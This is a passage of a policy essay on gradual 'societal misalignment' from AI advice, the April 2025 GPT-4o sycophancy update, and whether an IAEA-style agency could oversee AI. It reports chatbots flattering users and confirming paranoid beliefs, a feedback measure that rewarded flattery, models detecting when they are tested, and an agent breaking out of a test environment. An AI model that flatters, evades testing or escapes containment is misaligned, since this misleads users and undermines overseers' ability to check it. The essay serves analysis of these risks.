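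The best evidence from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic produced with outside researchers, including a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment". The study used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

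Some of the cases are disturbing. Claude told users who believed they were being followed that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and later complained that "it wasn't me". One person asked whether to shower or eat first. These users resemble the young people Altman described to the bankers, but he called such dependence "really common", and the study's examples of moderate or severe dependence come from 3,850 conversations, about a quarter of one per cent of the total. That low share doesn't refute him, because it counts conversations rather than people, about 40% of the traffic was software work, and ChatGPT may attract different users.

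The researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether Claude made people dependent or whether people already in trouble turned to Claude. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide. As in the experiments on flattery, users rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average.

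None of this establishes that society as a whole is drifting. Effects on individuals can fade, cancel out or provoke a reaction, as happened with "delve". To show a drift in opinion, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and find that their views moved towards those in the answers of the models they use, and moved earlier where people adopted AI earlier. To show a drift in delegation, they would need records from hospitals, companies and governments of how often staff overrule an AI's advice, including when it is poor, and whether they could still manage without it. In both cases, they would also have to show that people would reject the outcome if they saw it clearly, because a change of mind for good reasons is not a misalignment.

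The evidence from the top of government is mostly anecdotal. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, cited this in The Washington Times (2025) as a sign that Altman's scenario might already have arrived. But Kristersson also said he asked whether his government should "think the complete opposite", which suggests he was testing views he already held, unlike the president in Altman's story.

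### The flattering update

OpenAI had a small case of societal misalignment in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

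*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the cause. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main measure that had been limiting flattery.

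Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the checks a model had to pass before release included neither a test for sycophancy nor the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

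The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the same day that he thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the expert testers (Willison, 2025). The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, arguing that strange behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, and that holding up a release on a hunch feels risky when so many other measures look fine. Both points are fair, but users' approval was a particularly poor reason to overrule the testers. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model will score better in a trial that asks whether they like it.

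OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. It also said it had not announced the update because it had expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

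### Who decides

The phrase "no particular ill intention" fits this episode, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted ChatGPT to encourage people's worst impulses. But the phrase excludes only malice, not carelessness or a decision to run a risk that people inside the company already knew about. Identifiable people decided to go ahead even though the harm was foreseeable. Researchers had shown in 2023 that training on human feedback can make models sycophantic, and OpenAI's own testers had raised doubts about this model.

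Critics make a similar argument about the industry as a whole. Cheng and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, because it keeps people coming back. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a fierce attack on Altman's whole outlook, insists that he knows about the damage AI is doing. It cites eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, which allege that ChatGPT encouraged people to kill themselves or others. The critics argue that a company can't treat such harms as accidents if it can see them coming and profits from the product that causes them.

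Altman's descriptions of the harm leave out the companies that build AI systems, set their defaults and sell them, which makes their role harder to see. In Dubai he spoke of AI systems that are simply present in society while things go wrong, and in 2025 he spoke of society handing over its decisions. Kendal argued that if leaders came to defer to AI, power would pass to the corporations and engineers who "design, train and tweak the algorithms". He added that Altman was speeding this up, since OpenAI had just offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for a dollar for the next year.

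A company could use advertising to steer people on purpose, with much the same result. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time when a chatbot was free to promote it. Labelling the products as sponsored and telling people in advance about the promotion lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shoppers valued what they had chosen at least as highly as people who had chosen without the chatbot's persuasion, so few would have had reason to complain. Altman told Cowen that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT, though he expected OpenAI to try some form of advertising. Someone at each company has to make the commercial decision about where to draw that line.

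OpenAI can reply that it withdrew the update within days, publicly explained its mistake and changed its procedures. Altman also told Cowen that in the summer of 2025 the company had heavily restricted ChatGPT to protect teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, which angered most of its users. A company that cared only about keeping people engaged would have been unlikely to do that. He added that OpenAI would lift some of the restrictions for adults now that it had other protections in place.

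That is a reasonable defence against the charge of indifference, but it doesn't make the harm an accident. The critics are right about the GPT-4o update, where one company made the decision and could reverse it. OpenAI could correct the flattery quickly because it was so blatant, though, and a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in place. The critics' argument is weaker when applied to slower delegation to AI, where thousands of employers and officials each make a sensible choice and no single firm could stop the process by holding back. But the companies still decide how hard to promote that delegation.

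### An AI chief executive

Altman's plans for his own company are the hardest to reconcile with a danger that nobody intends. In July 2025 he gave handing OpenAI over to a model as an example of the danger, but in October he told Cowen he would be ashamed if another big company got an AI chief executive first. He said he used the idea as a thought experiment in designing the organisation, asking what stood in the way and "How can we accelerate that?" He expected AI to run most of a sizeable division within a few years. He thought people's tendency to trust other people more than AI, "even if that's irrational", might slow the change. He was now treating people's reluctance to give up their own judgement as an obstacle, though in July he had worried about them giving it up.

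By June 2026 OpenAI's official position was more cautious. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They still planned to build an automated AI researcher, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. But people would set the direction, weigh the trade-offs and apply judgement.

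This division of labour would answer much of the worry about delegation if people kept the part reserved for them, which Altman and Pachocki describe as "deciding what is worth doing". But Altman told Cowen that the AI chief executive would be making the good decisions and "figuring out what to do" while he handled the public appearances.

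## Whether an agency modelled on the IAEA would address this risk

If no single company can stop people from handing their decisions to AI, governments may have to act together. Altman has called on and off since 2023 for an international agency for the most powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some reporters presented this proposal as his remedy for societal misalignment, although in Dubai he made it in reply to a different question. Whether such an agency would help depends on what IAEA inspectors do and how much of their work Altman wants it to copy.

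### How the IAEA works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each also signs a safeguards agreement, promising to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration. According to an IAEA brochure, a core inspection force of just over 275 people is responsible for 190 states.

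The basic method of IAEA inspectors is accounting. Suppose a power company declares 200 fuel assemblies. Inspectors count them, measure their contents and compare the results with the company's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. If they find only 198, someone has to account for the other two. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has moved the material. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, inspectors can make some routine visits unannounced and carry out a special inspection if a state's explanations are inadequate. Accounting alone cannot reveal a secret programme, so some states also accept an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take environmental samples beyond declared sites and enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice.

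Inspectors cannot force entry if a state refuses. The IAEA's Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the system strong on accountability but weak on correction. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, as any member may do on 90 days' notice. The board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

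### What Altman proposed

Altman set out the idea in May 2023, nine months before the Dubai interview, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) proposed an international authority over any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They considered the risks of existing AI similar to those of other internet technologies, and warned against applying such standards to it.

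Altman and two colleagues also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems", a separate idea that comes closer to the worry he raised in Dubai. Defaults determine how a model responds to users who have not asked for anything different, including how readily it flatters them or takes sides, so they matter a great deal when hundreds of millions of people use the same model. But the three men admitted they did not know how to design a democratic process for setting them.

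In Dubai, Al Olama asked Altman what single regulatory decision he would make if he were the UAE's AI minister for a day. Altman first suggested a sandbox, according to the ET Now transcript. People would live with new AI in a contained setting while officials watched what went right and wrong before writing any rules. He then changed his answer, saying the world would eventually need "some sort of global system" for the most powerful AI, and gave the IAEA as an example. This system would decide what audits and safety measures were required before anyone deployed a superintelligence. The sandbox arguably suits subtle misalignments better, because officials would watch people as well as test machines, though a short trial would miss misalignments that develop slowly.

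In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that creating an agency to license powerful AI was his "number one" recommendation. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. An international authority that can restrict deployment is hard to reconcile with his 2025 position.

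Altman returned to the nuclear model in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports him saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, and that it should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. In June Altman and Pachocki wrote that such an organisation should make it possible to slow the most advanced development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". By resilience they meant society's capacity to withstand and recover from disruption by AI, and they gave seat belts and driving licences as earlier examples. This version comes closest to the worry Altman raised in Dubai, because one of its reasons for slowing development is to give society time to adapt.

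Later versions of the proposal were weaker. In a July article for the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and share AI with countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In September OpenAI proposed international standards that "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). National governments would decide whether to adopt them. Yet in October Altman told staff that he preferred an IAEA-style regulator to a merger of the leading laboratories or the dominance of one company, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether he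 wants inspectors with the power to stop a release or a committee that writes standards.

### A model that passes every test

In one hypothetical case, the agency has all the powers proposed in 2023, and a company submits a new model designed to give advice. Inspectors test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, attack a power grid, copy itself to other computers or deceive its testers. It passes every test, and they approve it. Over the next five years, 200 million people come to rely on it for decisions about jobs, money and marriage. Hospitals and ministries adopt it too. The advice is usually good, and people gradually stop questioning it.

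Inspectors could examine a model properly before release and still miss this risk, because it depends on how many people come to rely on the model and how completely, which nobody can measure at that point. Nuclear accounting methods would not reveal the problem either. Inspectors use them to look for material that someone has diverted from its declared purpose, but people who depend on the model are using it exactly as its maker intended.

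IAEA inspectors keep returning to a plant while it operates. Altman spoke in Dubai only of checks before deployment, so an agency modelled more closely on the IAEA would suit his worry better than the one he described. Medical device regulators already monitor products in use. The US Food and Drug Administration, as Rost describes, collects reports of harm from devices and can order recalls. The European Union's AI Act also requires some providers to monitor their systems after sale.

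Reports of harm are of limited use when the people affected are satisfied, so the agency would need to measure dependence directly. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong in three of every hundred cases. At first doctors overrule it eight times, catching two of its mistakes but also rejecting six correct recommendations, so seven patients get the wrong treatment. Five years later the doctors overrule it only once, wrongly, and four patients get the wrong treatment. The hospital's results have improved, but its doctors no longer catch any of the model's mistakes, so a future fault in the model could reach patients unchecked. To notice this, an inspector would have to check which mistakes the doctors caught as well as the hospital's results.

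To monitor the advice chatbots give individuals, an agency would need data on how people use them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic and its research partners used software to find signs of dependence in conversations. An outside body with comparable access to several companies could track such dependence from year to year and check whether the companies' models shared the same biases. It should probably receive statistics rather than the conversations themselves, because a government that could read people's private chatbot conversations would have a dangerous means of controlling them.

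Rules on product design could reduce dependence without anyone reading users' conversations. A regulator could require medical software to record the doctor's opinion before showing its own, or forbid companies from training models on measures that reward flattery. California's legislature has passed SB 1119, which would address part of the problem by requiring age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children. OpenAI endorsed the bill (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But it would do nothing for adults who defer to a chatbot.

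National regulators could do most of this without a global agency. An international body would be more useful for managing competition between countries, since a government that slowed delegation on its own might fear falling behind. An agreement to slow development everywhere would ease that fear and give people time to adapt, but it would not reduce their reliance on models already in use.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

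*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics including Cha, Chesterman, and Law and Ho point out that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, which is scarce, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy.

Sastry and colleagues reply that regulators can count the advanced chips needed to build the most powerful models, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear treaties, thinks that a focus on chips could make verifying AI agreements about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that hardware controls become much less effective once someone releases a model's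 weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

This is a good reply to concerns about the race to build superintelligence, but it does little to address Altman's warning in Dubai about subtle societal misalignments. Inspectors who counted chips could learn that a company was running a very large model, but not whether its users were asking for recipes or letting it run their lives.

Testing the model itself raises different problems. Rost observes that an inspector can count a nuclear plant's centrifuges without being as capable as the plant, but that judging an AI system's abilities may require comparable ability. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors might eventually need AI to assess other AI, which would put them in much the same position as the president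 in Altman's story, who relies on advice that nobody can check.

States may also refuse inspection. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux, a researcher Hatz cites, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could suspect a US-led AI forum of the same aim. OpenAI has tried to allay that suspicion. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in May 2026 that China should be a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

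Supporters of an agency reply that states did eventually accept the IAEA during an arms race. A paper that proposes a counterpart for AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), argues that summits and shared scientific reports can help build agreement on risks, which is now missing. It also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, citing its record in monitoring and building consensus on safeguards.

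States had a practical reason to let IAEA inspectors in, since doing so gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. Altman's forum would similarly offer access to AI in return for following the rules. That could work well against bioweapons or rogue systems, but it could worsen societal misalignment by encouraging every member country to rely more heavily on the same few models.

### Whose interests the proposal serves

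Rules aimed at future superintelligence put little burden on a leading company today and leave its current products alone. Altman's change of tone between 2023 and 2025 made critics suspicious. Marcus, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, accused him of "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn" once the political mood in Washington had changed. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed more mildly that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the prevailing mood. Companies like OpenAI could still influence an international agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body meant to oversee it.

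This proposal gives little support to one common form of the charge, that big companies want rules to keep out small rivals. Altman and his co-authors exempted less capable systems in 2023, and Lehane asked in September 2026 for mandatory national requirements that would apply only to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories, including OpenAI. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that month, some of which it had previously declined to support.

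The charge is stronger for products already on sale. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for the most advanced models. He accepted that states could also protect young people, but none of his proposals would require OpenAI to measure how much adults depend on ChatGPT.

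Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. Altman reportedly told staff in October that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, and a company in that position has good reason to want rules that bind everyone. OpenAI has sometimes slowed down without such rules. By its own account, it paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

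### Oversight in late 2026

No international agency has the power to inspect AI companies, and the US government opposes creating one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said at a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". The United States still signed the summit's declaration, as did China and the European Union, but the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding cooperation, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

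The US government has relied on voluntary measures at home as well. Altman called its pre-release review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due in January. Such audits could show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but the announced commitments do not include studying how its products affect society.

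The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also hope to launch an industry standards body around the turn of the year but disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others. When Altman and Brockman called in November for shared limits on superintelligence, they did not say who would check that laboratories complied.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. That could help in a sudden emergency, but a gradual loss of human judgement produces no incident to report. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI the same month. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the meeting Altman repeated his warning about loss of control and concentrated power,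 and asked for common standards that would let countries verify compliance.

Some public bodies look at wider effects. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although Rost reports that the institute excludes broader societal harms from its remit. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", and requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. However, the definition ties these risks to a model's advanced capabilities, so it is uncertain whether it would cover harm from millions of people following good advice.

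The UN has the broadest mandate. In an August 2025 resolution, its General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 scientists to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, offers a plan for the dialogue. The panel could report on dependence on AI and shared influence, but it has no inspectors and cannot require companies to hand over the usage data it would need.
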